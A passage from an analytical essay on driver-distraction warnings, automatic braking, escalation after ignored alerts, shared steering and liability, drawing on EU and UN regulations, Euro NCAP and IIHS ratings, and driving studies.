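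A driver can check a collision alert by looking at the road, which is what the alert is meant to prompt. Alarm fatigue may therefore do less harm in a car than in a control room, and a sceptical driver may still look up but brake late. But a distracted driver is busy with something else, and Manzey and colleagues found that checking suffered under that condition. They didn't study driving, so their finding can only suggest what happens in a car.

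Lees and Lee divided 64 people aged 20 to 35 into four groups and had them drive in a simulator for about 27 minutes. One group had no alerts, and another had alerts only for the five events that called for action, such as a parked car pulling out. The other two groups heard the same five alerts plus 12 unnecessary ones, so only 29% of their alerts were accurate. For one of these groups, the extra alerts came with something visible, such as a vehicle drifting briefly into their lane. For the other, they came at apparently random moments. Half of each group also had to find matching phrases on a touchscreen.

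Drivers braked at 82% of the needless alerts they could understand and at 35% of those that seemed random. Part of this gap comes from the traffic, since a drifting vehicle is a reason to brake with or without an alert. Compliance in Meyer's sense counts all such braking, but a measure of responsiveness used to decide when a system should intervene should exclude braking that would have happened anyway. Even so, drivers who heard the understandable alerts braked more often at these events than drivers who had no alert.

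The after-effects are more useful for the Volvo argument. On a five-point trust scale, drivers gave the system with understandable extra alerts 3.8, the accurate system 3.3 and the system with random alerts 2.5, though the difference between the first two was too small to be meaningful. When action was needed, drivers who had heard understandable alerts braked more often than everyone else. Those who had heard random ones behaved much like drivers with no system, braking less and swerving more. The two systems with extra alerts were wrong equally often, so whether the driver can see a reason for an alert seems to matter more than whether it is right half the time.

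Lees and Lee also found a possible sign of overreliance. Among drivers without the touchscreen task, those with the accurate system were slower to lift off the accelerator than those with no system, perhaps because they were waiting for the alert. Distracted drivers reacted faster with any of the three systems than with none.

The study was small, and getting 17 alerts in under half an hour does not resemble ordinary driving. The researchers expect that understandable alerts could become annoying over time. In the last and most sudden event, when a car pulled out without notice, the type of system made no significant difference.

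### What the European rule requires

If drivers learn best from alerts they can predict, that is a reason to give every car the same limits. The European Union has done this for distraction warnings. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/* (2023) has applied to new types of vehicle since July 2024 and to all new vehicles, including buses and lorries, since July 2026. It requires a warning when a driver looks below the road view for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for 6 seconds at 20 to 50 km/h. Manufacturers must declare in advance the conditions in which they extend these limits by up to 1.5 seconds.

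The Commission gives practical reasons for limiting the rule to long visual distraction. Drivers and seating positions vary widely, and the technology was immature, so it wanted requirements that manufacturers could realistically meet. It also wanted to leave them free to choose their technology. The 3.5-second figure thus reflects what systems could do in 2023, and the text doesn't derive it from the point at which crashes become more likely.

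A fixed limit is also easy to test. An inspector sits in the car, looks ahead until the system rates them as attentive for at least 15 seconds, and then stares at a chosen spot, such as their lap, the gear shifter or the central screen. At 50 to 65 km/h, the system must warn them within 4 seconds, which includes half a second for measurement error. At 20 to 35 km/h, it must warn them within 6.5 seconds. If the system misses a spot, the inspector may repeat the test there twice, doing something different each time, because the Commission accepts that any system reading human behaviour will make mistakes. The car fails if the system misses both repeats.

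This procedure detects missed warnings but not needless ones. The European Commission asks manufacturers to minimise false warnings in real driving but sets no rate they must achieve. This is a serious gap, given how much harm false alerts can do.

A 3.5-second limit treats all drivers equally only if the camera can follow everyone's eyes. Manufacturers must provide evidence that their system works for a representative range of drivers, but the official spot check requires only one test driver, who by default has no glasses, hat or beard.

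The 3.5-second limit may also not apply during partial automation. Manufacturers may let the distraction warning switch off automatically while the car is steering and keeping speed, if the assistance system has suitable driver monitoring of its own.

Other countries are following the European approach. The EEA Joint Committee (2025) added the rule, now numbered 2023/2590, to the agreement that extends much of EU law to Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026) describes a proposal for a United Nations regulation based on the EU rule, and the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the text in March 2026.

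### What the safety ratings add

Euro NCAP, which tests new cars and publishes star ratings, goes further than the law. Since January 2026 its ratings have had four parts worth 100 points each, according to Euro NCAP. One part covers safe driving, and 15 of its points depend on how a car handles driver distraction. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) assigns five points each to long distraction, repeated short distraction and phone use.

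| | EU rule | Euro NCAP 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Single long look away | Warning after at most 3.5 s (50 km/h and above) or 6 s (20 km/h and above) | Counts as distraction after 3 to 4 s, from 20 km/h |
| Where the driver is looking | Below the road view | Anywhere away from the road ahead, including side windows and passengers |
| Repeated short looks | No requirement | 10 s in total within 30 s, or another method that Euro NCAP accepts |
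| Phone use | No separate requirement | Separate test, including a phone held near the windscreen |
| Switching off | Allowed; the warning returns at the next start | Allowed, but not with a single push of a button |

The limit on repeated looks addresses a weakness in the European rule, which requires manufacturers to ignore only interruptions of up to 50 milliseconds when timing a look away from the road. A driver can therefore still reset the timer by alternating 3 seconds on a phone with half a second on the road. Under Euro NCAP's count, that driver would reach 10 seconds of looking away after 11.5 seconds, as long as the manufacturer doesn't treat half a second as a full return to the road.

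Donmez, Boyle and Lee (2007), in *SAfety VEhicles using adaptive Interface Technology (Task 4)*, tested a formula that combines single and repeated looks and is the same for everyone:

distraction score = 0.2 × length of the current look away + 0.8 × total time looking away in the last 3 seconds

A mild light came on at a score of 2 seconds and a stronger one at 2.5. A driver who had been looking at a screen for 1.5 seconds and away from the road for 2.2 of the last 3 seconds would score 2.06 and see the mild light. In a simulator, 29 drivers looked at the screen less often with the lights than without them. Their braking and steering did not improve significantly, so the safety benefit remains uncertain.

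Euro NCAP has also adopted something close to Volvo's timing principle. To earn the points for intervention, a car must give its collision alert or brake automatically at least 0.2 seconds earlier for a distracted driver than for an attentive one, and it must switch to the more sensitive setting within a second of the driver looking away. For a long look at a mirror or the instruments, which can be part of driving, the protocol awards points for this change but not for a warning. The 0.2-second minimum is less than half the gap that Ljung Aust and colleagues suggest.

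Drivers cannot adjust the sensitivity of the monitoring. A car that adjusts its collision systems in this way may, however, stop giving distraction warnings for the rest of the trip once the driver has acknowledged one. That reduces annoyance, but it also lets drivers who don't want warnings stop them by acknowledging one. In the EU, the legally required warning for looking down would still apply unless the driver had switched it off.

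Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) is meant to make test results repeatable. Laboratories check a random selection of at least half the looking directions a manufacturer claims to cover, with the test driver wearing a cap, a woolly hat, sunglasses or a face mask. Long-distraction warnings may be off by up to 0.2 seconds. Manufacturers must also show that the system works for drivers aged 16 to 80 and for all skin tones. On public roads, a tester notes every needless warning, such as one that sounds while the tester is watching the road, and Euro NCAP can withhold points if drivers are likely to find the system unacceptable. The road test checks directly for false alerts, but Euro NCAP publishes no maximum rate here either.

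A car that learned its driver's habits would be hard to assess this way. Laboratories test a new car as the manufacturer delivers it, with at most 100 km of driving beforehand to calibrate its collision sensors, so they would see the factory settings and not how the car behaved after a year with one owner.

### The objection that one threshold suits nobody

A single limit for all drivers ignores differences between them. Smith and Zhang report large differences in how many needless alerts people will tolerate. Donmez and colleagues found that drivers aged 65 to 75 accepted and trusted distraction alerts more than those aged 35 to 55, even when the system made mistakes. In the Toyota researchers' traffic-light study, the same warning slowed some people down and sped others up. A limit chosen for the average driver could therefore give some drivers needless alerts and alert others too late.

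The limits are inconsistent even for the same driver. At 49 km/h, a driver can look down for 6 seconds and cover 82 metres before the European warning. At 50 km/h, the limit is 3.5 seconds, or 49 metres. At 130 km/h, it is still 3.5 seconds, or 126 metres.

Ljung Aust and colleagues would answer that people differ much less in how they drive than in what they like. Most drivers practise for hundreds of hours a year, the road leaves little room for unusual speeds or distances, and other drivers soon object to anyone who tries them. The range of normal driving is therefore narrow and similar from person to person, so a car can act when someone goes outside it, whatever the reason. This argument is stronger for detecting trouble than for responding to it, because two people who drift out of their lane in the same way may still react differently to the alert.

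Making alerts too sophisticated is also risky. Lees and Lee warn that a more complex, adaptive system might give fewer false alarms but still lose drivers' trust if more of the remaining errors make no sense to them. Smith and Zhang add that if a system adapts faster than its driver, the two could react to each other in an unstable way. Drivers who change or share cars would also have to relearn the alerts.

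The strongest reply is that the European limits are maximums. A manufacturer may warn earlier than 3.5 seconds, and the European Commission allows warnings to adapt to previous events, the driver's behaviour, the road and the weather. Manufacturers may therefore lawfully tailor warnings to the driver as long as this only makes the warnings earlier. The distraction system is not allowed to identify the driver, so a lasting profile would need another way to recognise them, such as their key. The Commission also plans to adopt further requirements by July 2027, which could cover repeated glances and cognitive distraction.

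Setting the same maximum warning delay for all drivers, while allowing systems to warn earlier, answers much of the objection about timing. But it does little for Bart, the simulated driver who is distracted most of the time and hardly responds to alerts. He will usually ignore an alert whether it comes after 2 seconds or 3.5, so a rule meant to serve every driver has to include a stronger intervention than a chime.

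## The view that the car should act when the driver does not respond

Alerts protect only drivers who respond to them. Those who don't may be ill, asleep, absorbed in a phone or used to ignoring the sound, and they need protection most. Supporters of escalation and automatic braking conclude that the car must be able to act without the driver's cooperation.

Repeating an ignored alert is a poor substitute for intervening. Suppose again that a distracted driver is equally likely to be Homer, the simulated driver who heeds 90% of alerts, or Bart, who heeds 1%. The first alert has a 46% chance of working. A driver who ignores it is probably Bart, so a second alert has only a 9% chance of working. If that is ignored too, a third has a 2% chance. A different kind of alert may do better than these figures suggest, since a driver who missed a light might feel a vibration, but at some point it is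 sensible to infer that the driver will not respond.

With automatic emergency braking, a car acts in the last second or two before a collision. With escalation, it takes control only after the driver has ignored a series of alerts, whether or not anything is in the way.

### Braking at the last moment

Emergency braking depends on the time to collision and doesn't need an estimate of the driver's attention, so it can protect both attentive and distracted drivers.

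The car has very little time to act. A car travelling at speed v and braking at a steady rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At speed v it would cover that distance in v/2a seconds, so this is the time to collision at the last point where braking at that rate can still avoid a stationary object. UN Regulation 171, an international rule on driver assistance, treats a collision as imminent when braking at less than 5 metres per second squared can no longer prevent it. At 50 km/h, that point comes 1.4 seconds before impact. Braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, can still avoid the collision until 0.9 seconds before impact. The car therefore has about half a second to act, and the Volvo researchers estimated that a driver needs at least that long just to look up from a screen. If the car waited to find out whether an alert had worked, it would use up all of that time.

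Nearly all new cars in the United States already have automatic braking. In 2016, 20 manufacturers promised to fit it to at least 95% of their vehicles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, reports in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) that they have now done so for vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. The promise was undemanding, since a system could qualify by slowing a car from 25 to 15 miles an hour in a test, and a crash at 15 still has 36% of the energy of one at 25. IIHS adds that many current systems do much better.

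*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024) requires automatic braking, including for pedestrians, and forward-collision warning on all new light vehicles. Systems will have to prevent crashes with other vehicles at up to 62 miles an hour and detect pedestrians in the dark. Carmakers have until 2029 to comply, but in late November 2026 NHTSA said it wanted to extend the deadline to 2031.

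The obvious objection is that the car may brake needlessly. As with alerts, even a very good system could do this more often than it prevents a crash. By the earlier estimate, a car has a 9% chance of striking another vehicle from behind during its life of about 155,000 miles. If it braked needlessly once every 100,000 miles, it would do so about 1.6 times in its life, or 17 times for every such crash. Even if the system prevented all of these crashes, it would be worth having only if a needless stop did less than a seventeenth of the harm of a crash. That seems likely on an empty road but much less likely with a lorry close behind.

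The main reply is that the car should brake only under narrow conditions. Many apparent emergencies resolve themselves within a second, as when the car ahead turns off, so a system that waits until the last moment will make fewer mistakes. It can also avoid intervening when the driver is already braking or steering away. The US standard includes NHTSA's procedures for testing false activation, but track tests cover only a few set situations and cannot show how often cars brake needlessly on real roads.

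The longer a car waits for the driver to respond, the harder it must brake to stop in time. A system that could detect an impaired driver could start sooner and brake more gently. Hafidi, De Giovanni and colleagues (2026), in *Drowsiness-Aware Adaptive Autonomous Braking System based on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained software to do this in a simulator. It estimates drowsiness from two-minute stretches of the driver's heart signal, which a chest band could supply, and combines this with the car's speed, the distance to the car ahead and how fast that distance is changing. In 30,000 seconds of testing, the car was closer than the safe distance for a total of 0.9 seconds, always while the driver was drowsy.

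The test by Hafidi and colleagues had no human driver. They represented drowsiness as a delay in carrying out the software's own commands, so the result shows that software can compensate for a known delay. Two minutes of heartbeat data might reveal fatigue, but a glance at a phone ends long before that much data can be collected.

### Escalation after ignored alerts

Escalation is meant for drivers who stop paying attention and do not start again. Most of the detailed work on it concerns partial automation, where the car can stay in its lane and slow down while it waits for the driver to respond.

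IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024) describes how the institute tests whether a car acts when the driver does not respond. A test driver switches the system on at the speed limit, or at 45 miles an hour on a track, and watches the road for at least five seconds. The driver then looks down at the middle of the steering wheel and picks up a smartphone-sized foam block with both hands. A colleague in the passenger seat watches the traffic. The test ends when the car has slowed by 10 miles an hour, when its lane centring switches off, or when 35 seconds have passed with no slowing. IIHS runs the test three times and counts the worst result.

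To get the top rating for its reminders, a system must give two kinds of alert, such as a light and a sound, within 10 seconds. Within 20 seconds it must add a third kind or begin to slow the car. Tugging the seat belt and briefly pulsing the brakes count as alerts, so there is no sharp boundary between alerting the driver and taking control.

IIHS then looks for three emergency measures. The car must start slowing within 35 seconds, to a stop or to no more than 10 miles an hour. It must call for help, through the manufacturer's service or the emergency services. It must also lock the driver out of the automation until they switch the car off and on again. A system with all three gets the top rating for emergency procedures, and each missing measure lowers the rating by one grade.

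IIHS reasons that a driver who ignores alerts for 35 seconds is either in distress or misusing the system. The call for help can bring an ambulance to a driver who has had a stroke, and the lockout gives a driver who was watching a film a reason not to do it again.

The lockout must not begin until the driver has taken over, because cutting the steering support to punish an inattentive driver would leave nobody steering. Once the driver is steering, the lockout's effect on attention is uncertain. It takes lane centring away from someone who has just shown that they don't watch the road, but the Mercedes touchscreen study found longer glances away from the road when the car was steering, so driving by hand may make that person watch the road more.

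False alarms do less harm here than in emergency braking, which gives the driver no chance to correct the mistake. If the camera wrongly classes an attentive driver as distracted, the driver hears the alert and can correct it by looking ahead or taking the wheel. The car stops by mistake only if the camera is wrong and the driver ignores every step.

Escalating through alerts delays the car's intervention. At 70 miles an hour, a car covers 1.1 kilometres in 35 seconds, and a crash caused by a five-second glance at a text would come before the first alert that IIHS requires. Escalation can't replace emergency braking, and IIHS marks down systems that work with emergency braking switched off.

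Stopping can be dangerous too. A car that cannot change lanes by itself has to stop in its current lane, which may be the fast lane of a motorway. Slowing gradually gives the traffic behind more time to react, and hazard lights help, but a stationary car in a live lane is still dangerous. Advocates can fairly reply that a moving car with nobody in charge is worse.

### How the 14 tested systems did

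IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (March 2024) covers 14 systems from nine manufacturers. None earned a good rating overall. Teammate on the Lexus LS was rated acceptable, Super Cruise on the GMC Sierra and one of two systems on the Nissan Ariya were rated marginal, and the other 11 were rated poor.

The table counts the systems at each grade in five of the seven categories, from the full results in IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards*.

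| Category | Good | Acceptable | Marginal | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Attention reminders | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Emergency procedures | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Cooperative steering | 11 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Safety features | 3 | 2 | 1 | 8 |

Teammate gave its first two kinds of alert after 4 seconds and began to slow the car after 16. Nissan's hands-on system alerted the driver at about 6 seconds but didn't pulse the brakes until about 21, just past the 20-second limit. Seven systems did not give two kinds of alert within 15 seconds.

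Systems with good reminders often lacked good emergency procedures. Both Ford systems had top marks for reminders but only one of the three emergency measures, so they depended heavily on the driver's response. Tesla's Autopilot, BMW's system and Mercedes' had poor reminders but two emergency measures. The two Genesis systems and one from Lexus took no emergency action, however long the driver ignored the reminders.

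Only GM's Super Cruise had all three measures, but its driver monitoring was poor. An escalation sequence can't start until the car detects that the driver is looking away.

The overall rating is based on total penalty points. Poor grades for monitoring, reminders and emergency procedures add 30 points each. A poor grade for safety features, which means failing at least three of six tests on seat belts, emergency braking and lane-keeping, adds 50. A total under 10 is good, 10 to 29 acceptable, 30 to 49 marginal, and 50 or more poor. Teammate had 21 points and Super Cruise 46. Oddly, a system that called for help but never slowed the car would get only 15 points for its emergency procedures, and could still rate as acceptable if it did everything else well.

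Some manufacturers did not accept the premise. CleanTechnica's *IIHS Gives Poor Rating To Automated Driving Systems From Tesla* (2024) quotes GM's reply that Super Cruise "is meant to serve as an enhancement to the driving experience", and Mercedes' reply that the test covers safeguards against misuse, not how well the systems perform. Mercedes is right about what the test measures. A good rating would show that a car acts on schedule when the driver does not respond, but not that it crashes less.

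These results are now old. Tesla's cars were running software from before a December 2023 recall, and IIHS expected quick improvements because some fixes needed only a software update. But in January 2026 its ratings page still listed the same 14 systems, from model years 2021 to 2024, so it doesn't show whether those improvements happened. The page does list a requirement that the 2024 protocol lacked, that the automation must not work above 80 miles an hour.

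### What UN Regulation 171 requires

The IIHS standard is voluntary. UN Regulation 171 is binding, and 61 parties to a UN agreement on vehicle rules apply it, though the United States does not. The original text, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), covers partial automation and took effect in September 2024.

The regulation sets separate timetables for a driver who looks away and for one who lets go of the wheel. The table gives the latest time for each step, counted from the moment the driver becomes disengaged. The last column is for a driver who keeps watching the road, in which case the car may make its first request five seconds later.

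| Step | IIHS, for top marks | Regulation 171, eyes off the road | Regulation 171, hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alert | 10 s, two kinds | 5 s, usually two kinds | 10 s, visual |
| Stronger alert | 20 s, third kind or slowing | 8 s | 20 s, with sound or vibration |
| Instruction to take over the driving | None | 13 s | None |
| Car begins to slow or stop | 35 s | 18 s | 30 s |
| Call for help | Yes | Not in the sequence | Not in the sequence |
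| Lockout for the rest of the drive | After one slowdown | After more than one stop, at the latest | After more than one stop, at the latest |

For a driver who looks away, the legal minimum is much faster than the IIHS standard, at 18 seconds compared with 35. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 600 metres in the extra 17 seconds. IIHS is stricter about what follows, with a call for help and a lockout after a single slowdown. The UN sequence is also flexible, as a manufacturer can skip steps or start at a later one.

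At the end of the sequence, the car must come to a safe stop. If its system can suggest or begin lane changes, it must also be able to move towards a slower or emergency lane on a motorway when that is safe. This partly answers the worry about stopping in traffic, but only for cars with such systems.

The driver can end the sequence by looking back at the road for as little as 0.2 seconds. The regulation requires manufacturers to address drivers who keep looking away after brief glances at the road, for instance by requiring a longer look, but it lets them choose the method. If the method is weak, a driver who learns the timing of the sequence could take advantage of it.

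All of this applies only while the assistance is on. Regulation 171 provides no such sequence for a driver who is steering by hand and ignoring a gaze warning. That driver has emergency braking and lane-keeping to fall back on. This is a large gap for someone like Bart, since people also use phones in cars that aren't steering themselves.

The rules are also moving towards letting cars do more. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records the adoption of further amendments. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), these allow cars to begin manoeuvres by themselves off motorways and while the driver's hands are off the wheel. They also tighten the monitoring and warning rules, so cars approved under the amendments may follow a different timetable from the one above.

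During the discussions, Norway's representative welcomed the better monitoring but warned that the extensions could bring assisted driving too close to automated driving. China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier version was safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that each phase added new uses and was not meant to correct safety defects, which did not really answer the question.

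### When driver and car both steer

Taking control need not mean taking all of it. In shared control, engineers combine the driver's commands with the car's in several ways.

Blended steering averages the two commands:

steering angle = λ × driver's angle + (1 − λ) × car's angle

λ (lambda) is the weight given to the driver's steering command. If λ is 0.5, and the driver's command is 10 degrees and the software's is 2, the car turns the wheels 6 degrees. Lowering λ when the driver is distracted gives the software's command more weight. The method works when the two commands roughly agree, but otherwise the average can be worse than either one. If the driver swerves left around an obstacle and the software would steer right, an even blend steers the car straight into it.

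In a second design, a motor pushes the steering wheel towards the angle the software selects, and the driver can go along with the push or resist it. The driver and the car always share one steering angle, and the driver can feel which way the software is steering without looking at a display, which could help someone who is looking at a phone. But a light push does little if the driver grips the wheel too tightly for it to turn, and a strong push could work against a driver who is steering correctly.

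Minimal correction leaves the driver's command alone unless it would be unsafe, and then changes it as little as possible. Suppose the car must steer at least 3 degrees to the right to stay on the road. If the driver steers 5 degrees, the car adds nothing. If the driver steers 1 degree, it adds 2. An attentive driver would rarely notice such a system, and it doesn't need to detect whether the driver is distracted. Its usefulness depends on how accurately the software determines what is safe, and a cautious setting would make it a constant nuisance.

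IIHS tests whether a system keeps working when the driver also steers. The test driver gently steers to within 30 centimetres of the lane marking, as if to avoid a pothole, and holds the car there for five seconds. Eleven of the 14 systems kept supporting the steering throughout. Super Cruise and both Tesla systems switched off and had to be turned back on by hand, which discourages drivers from touching the wheel.

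### Settling a disagreement

Sometimes the driver has a reason that the car's sensors have missed. Nguyen, Aasi and colleagues (2025), in *SAFe-Copilot*, argue that averaging the driver's path with the car's loses the purpose behind each, so the car should first work out what the driver is trying to do, then settle any conflict between that aim and its own. MIT and the Toyota Research Institute carried out the research, and the institute funded it.

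Their software first turns numbers into words. For example, it labels the car's planned path "stop" if the path is very short and "turn" if it goes far enough to one side. It describes the driver's braking as "light" or "strong" and includes details such as a glance to the left. OpenAI's o3, a language model that can read images, receives this text with three pictures of the road taken half a second apart. It infers what the driver probably intends, then picks the driver's plan, the car's plan or a mixture of both.

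In one scenario, a driver brakes hard and glances left while the car plans to continue at 20 miles an hour. The images show a fire engine approaching, and the model infers that the driver is giving way. In another, glare has washed out the camera image, and the model defers to the driver. In a third, the driver steers left around an open car door, across a solid yellow line and towards oncoming traffic. The model classes crossing the line as temporarily necessary and combines the driver's plan with the car's to produce a safer path.

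Nguyen and colleagues tested SAFe-Copilot with a simulated driver whose plans were right 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. Fixed rules written by a language model accepted only 53% to 60% of the driver's good plans, partly because the rules banned crossing solid lines outright. SAFe-Copilot accepted all of them. When the driver was right half the time, it also accepted about 13% of the bad plans. The figures for the least reliable driver are inconsistent, since the reported accuracy of 90% and the other scores imply that the driver was right 40% of the time, not 25%.

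So the software never overrode a driver who was right, but it sometimes let a driver who was wrong proceed. That is a reasonable balance for drivers who are paying attention. When the driver is distracted, failing to stop a bad plan matters more, because those are the plans the system is supposed to catch.

The researchers also showed the 40 scenarios to 38 people, who agreed with the software's choice 92% of the time. However, these people were judging still pictures with time to think, rather than being overruled while driving. In a further simulator test, the car asked for human help whenever its own plans were too uncertain. The collision rate fell from 46% to 39%, which is still far too high for real roads. This approach also assumes that the human is ready to help, which a distracted driver is not.

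Nguyen and colleagues leave tests with human drivers for future work. Speed will matter in those tests, because a disagreement over the steering can end within a second, and large language models often take longer than that to answer.

### The driver's right to override

Under Regulation 171, the driver has priority in most conflicts with the system. If the driver brakes harder than the system, its speed control switches off until the driver turns it back on. Pressing the accelerator harder also overrides the speed control, but the system resumes afterwards. The driver can override the lane centring by steering, which must not take more than 50 newtons of force, roughly the weight of a 5-kilogram bag. The driver can also switch the system off at any time.

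Easy override is the best reply to the objection that the car may be wrong. A driver who has seen the fire engine can take back control without having to justify it. Easy override also limits the harm from a mistaken intervention, which lasts only until the driver corrects it.

Treating every driver input as a decision works less well when the driver is the problem. The car can measure the force on a pedal but not the reason for it, and a startled driver may press the wrong one. An unconscious driver slumped against the wheel may push it with more than 50 newtons and so overrule the car.

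One compromise is to base priority on whether the driver is braking or accelerating and whether they are looking at the road. Braking by the driver should almost always take priority. There is much less reason to give priority to a driver who accelerates towards an obstacle while looking at a phone, and the car could require a second, deliberate press before it accelerates. But a driver might have good reason to accelerate, such as fleeing a fire or an attacker, so this rule should only delay the override, not forbid it.

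### Who is responsible

If a car can act without the driver, or against the driver's wishes, it may become unclear who is responsible for the result. Under Regulation 171, the driver remains fully responsible, even for a manoeuvre that the car began. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, objects to this arrangement in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). Its automation specialist, Frank Mütze, points out that drivers stay "100% legally responsible" while the car does more and more of the driving. People are bad at watching a machine for long periods and then stepping in at once, so the rule makes them responsible for a task they are likely to fail.

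The difficulty is greatest during a controlled stop. Regulation 171 defines a disengaged driver as one whom the system has judged unable to drive safely. The car stops because of that judgement, yet the driver is still formally in charge during the stop. Keeping the driver in charge makes sense if they chose to watch a film, but it is hard to defend if they have had a heart attack and the car then stops badly and someone runs into it.

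The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, bases responsibility on who is driving. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, it wants users not to be held responsible while an automated system performs the driving task. Under partial automation, the driver remains responsible. A controlled stop fits neither case well, because the car is doing all the driving but the law classes the system as assistance.

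Courts can divide blame between the driver and the manufacturer where the regulation does not. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver 67% responsible for a 2019 crash in Florida that killed a young woman and badly injured her companion. The driver had been using Autopilot and was reaching for a dropped phone. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal, arguing that the driver alone was at fault because he had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator. The verdict shows that a driver's duty to pay attention may not fully protect a manufacturer whose safeguards were weak, though it does not bind other courts.

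In the EU, a person injured by a faulty product can claim against its maker, whatever traffic law says about the driver. Directive 2024/2853 extends these rules to software and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Needless braking that causes a crash could therefore lead to a claim against the carmaker. The injured person would still have to show that the braking was a defect, which is hard without data from the car.

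A log of the driver's gaze, the alerts, the pedals and the car's own commands could show whether the driver ignored three warnings or never received one. Regulation 171 already requires manufacturers to monitor their systems in use, and the 2026 amendments include compulsory reports of serious incidents. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2025) describes guidance on a database through which approval authorities can share reports of such incidents. ETSC wants an independent EU agency to investigate crashes, modeled on NHTSA, which can also order recalls.

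The original regulation defines a safety-critical event as a collision that happens while the system is on and either injures someone badly enough to need medical help or sets off an airbag or similar device. "On" includes standby, so a manufacturer can't avoid the definition by having the system hand back control a second before impact. Needless braking that only frightens the driver behind doesn't count, and without reports of such cases regulators can't easily work out how often cars brake needlessly.

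## The view that drivers should be kept involved in the driving

An escalation sequence starts only after a driver has stopped paying attention. Supporters of keeping drivers involved would rather address the cause of the inattention, which they think is the automation itself. Partial automation controls the steering and speed and leaves the driver to watch a system that rarely goes wrong. A driver who still does part of the steering has a reason to keep watching, so the car should need fewer alerts and emergency stops.

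*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) made this argument about industrial plants and aircraft. Even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens, yet automation leaves people with that job. Their skills also fade through disuse, although they need those skills most when the automation fails.

Preventing distraction is most attractive for drivers who ignore alerts, because it lowers p, the chance in the expected-cost rule that the driver is distracted, whether or not alerts work. Suppose a more active role halved the distraction of Bart, the simulated driver who ignores almost every alert. When the chance of a hazard is 0.01, his expected loss from silence would fall from 8 to 4. That is less than the expected loss of 5 from taking control, so the car could stay silent. The halving is only an illustration, and the case for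 involvement depends on whether a real design could come close to it.

### What happens to attention when the car steers

In the field trial described in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, 29 people drove for four weeks with Volvo's Pilot Assist available. In the last two weeks, they were more likely to be handling something distracting, or to have both hands off the wheel, with Pilot Assist on than when driving manually. Two of the three groups had become worse since the first two weeks, while the third often did these things from the start.

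The AAA Foundation (2023), a US road-safety research charity, found signs that drivers in an experiment paid more attention to the road with partial automation than without it. But after about six weeks of using the system, their attention fell significantly, at least on easy roads. Physiological measures of workload did not show the same pattern. If the decline is real, short tests would not detect it.

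In *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) surveyed 604 users of systems from General Motors, Nissan and Tesla. Users of all three makes said they were more likely to do other things while the system was on than when driving unassisted.

Boredom is only one possible reason drivers look away. The simulated drivers built by Jokinen and colleagues never get bored, yet they look away for longer with lane centring because they lose less by doing so. Real drivers may make a similar calculation. In the Mercedes touchscreen data, Ebel and colleagues found that the odds of a driver using the map were 2.3 times as high when the car was steering as in manual driving, while use of ordinary buttons hardly changed.

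The best way to keep drivers attentive depends on why their attention drifts. If they are bored, any steady activity might help. If they look away because the car can manage without them, a token task won't change that, and the car would have to depend on what they do.

### Systems that let the driver steer

Car makers differ in whether lane centring stays on when a driver steers a little, for example to give a lorry more room. *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) compared owners of Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, which kept it on, with owners of Tesla's Autopilot and GM's Super Cruise, which switched it off.

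The researchers surveyed 1,260 owners who regularly used one of these systems. Each watched three videos filmed from the driver's seat of a car of the same make, with the automation on. In the first, the road was empty. In the second, the car passed a pickup towing a trailer that stayed on the lane line. In the third, the pickup and trailer had just been weaving in and out of their lane. The table shows the percentage of owners who said they would have no hands on the wheel.

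| Situation | Tesla (switches off) | GM (switches off) | Ford (stays on) | Nissan (stays on) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 7% | 9% | 11% | 4% |
| Trailer on the lane line | 8% | 10% | 7% | 4% |
| Weaving trailer | 9% | 11% | 7% | 3% |

After the researchers adjusted for how often people usually drove hands-free, owners of systems that stay on were 40% less likely than other owners to keep their hands off the wheel beside the steady trailer, and 48% less likely beside the weaving one. There was no meaningful difference on the empty road. These owners were also 26% to 36% more likely to say they would steer to one side of the lane, depending on the video.

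These are relative differences between small groups. Beside the weaving trailer, about 10% of owners of systems that switch off would have kept their hands off the wheel, compared with 5% of other owners. The 95% confidence intervals are 22% to 67% for the 48% figure and 9% to 61% for the 40% figure.

Mueller's explanation in IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) is that drivers may hesitate to steer if they have to reactivate the system every time. Yet most owners in all four groups, including Tesla's and GM's, believed that their system stayed on when they steered. If the design does influence drivers, it must do so through habit, without their being able to describe how the system works.

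The survey can't establish that design is the reason owners of the two kinds of system give different answers. People choose their cars, and someone who likes to have a hand on the wheel may prefer a Ford. Mueller and colleagues reduced this problem by adjusting for people's usual habits and for how they would steer without the system, but they could not adjust for differences they hadn't measured. With only two makes on each side, anything else that Ford and Nissan share could also explain the result.

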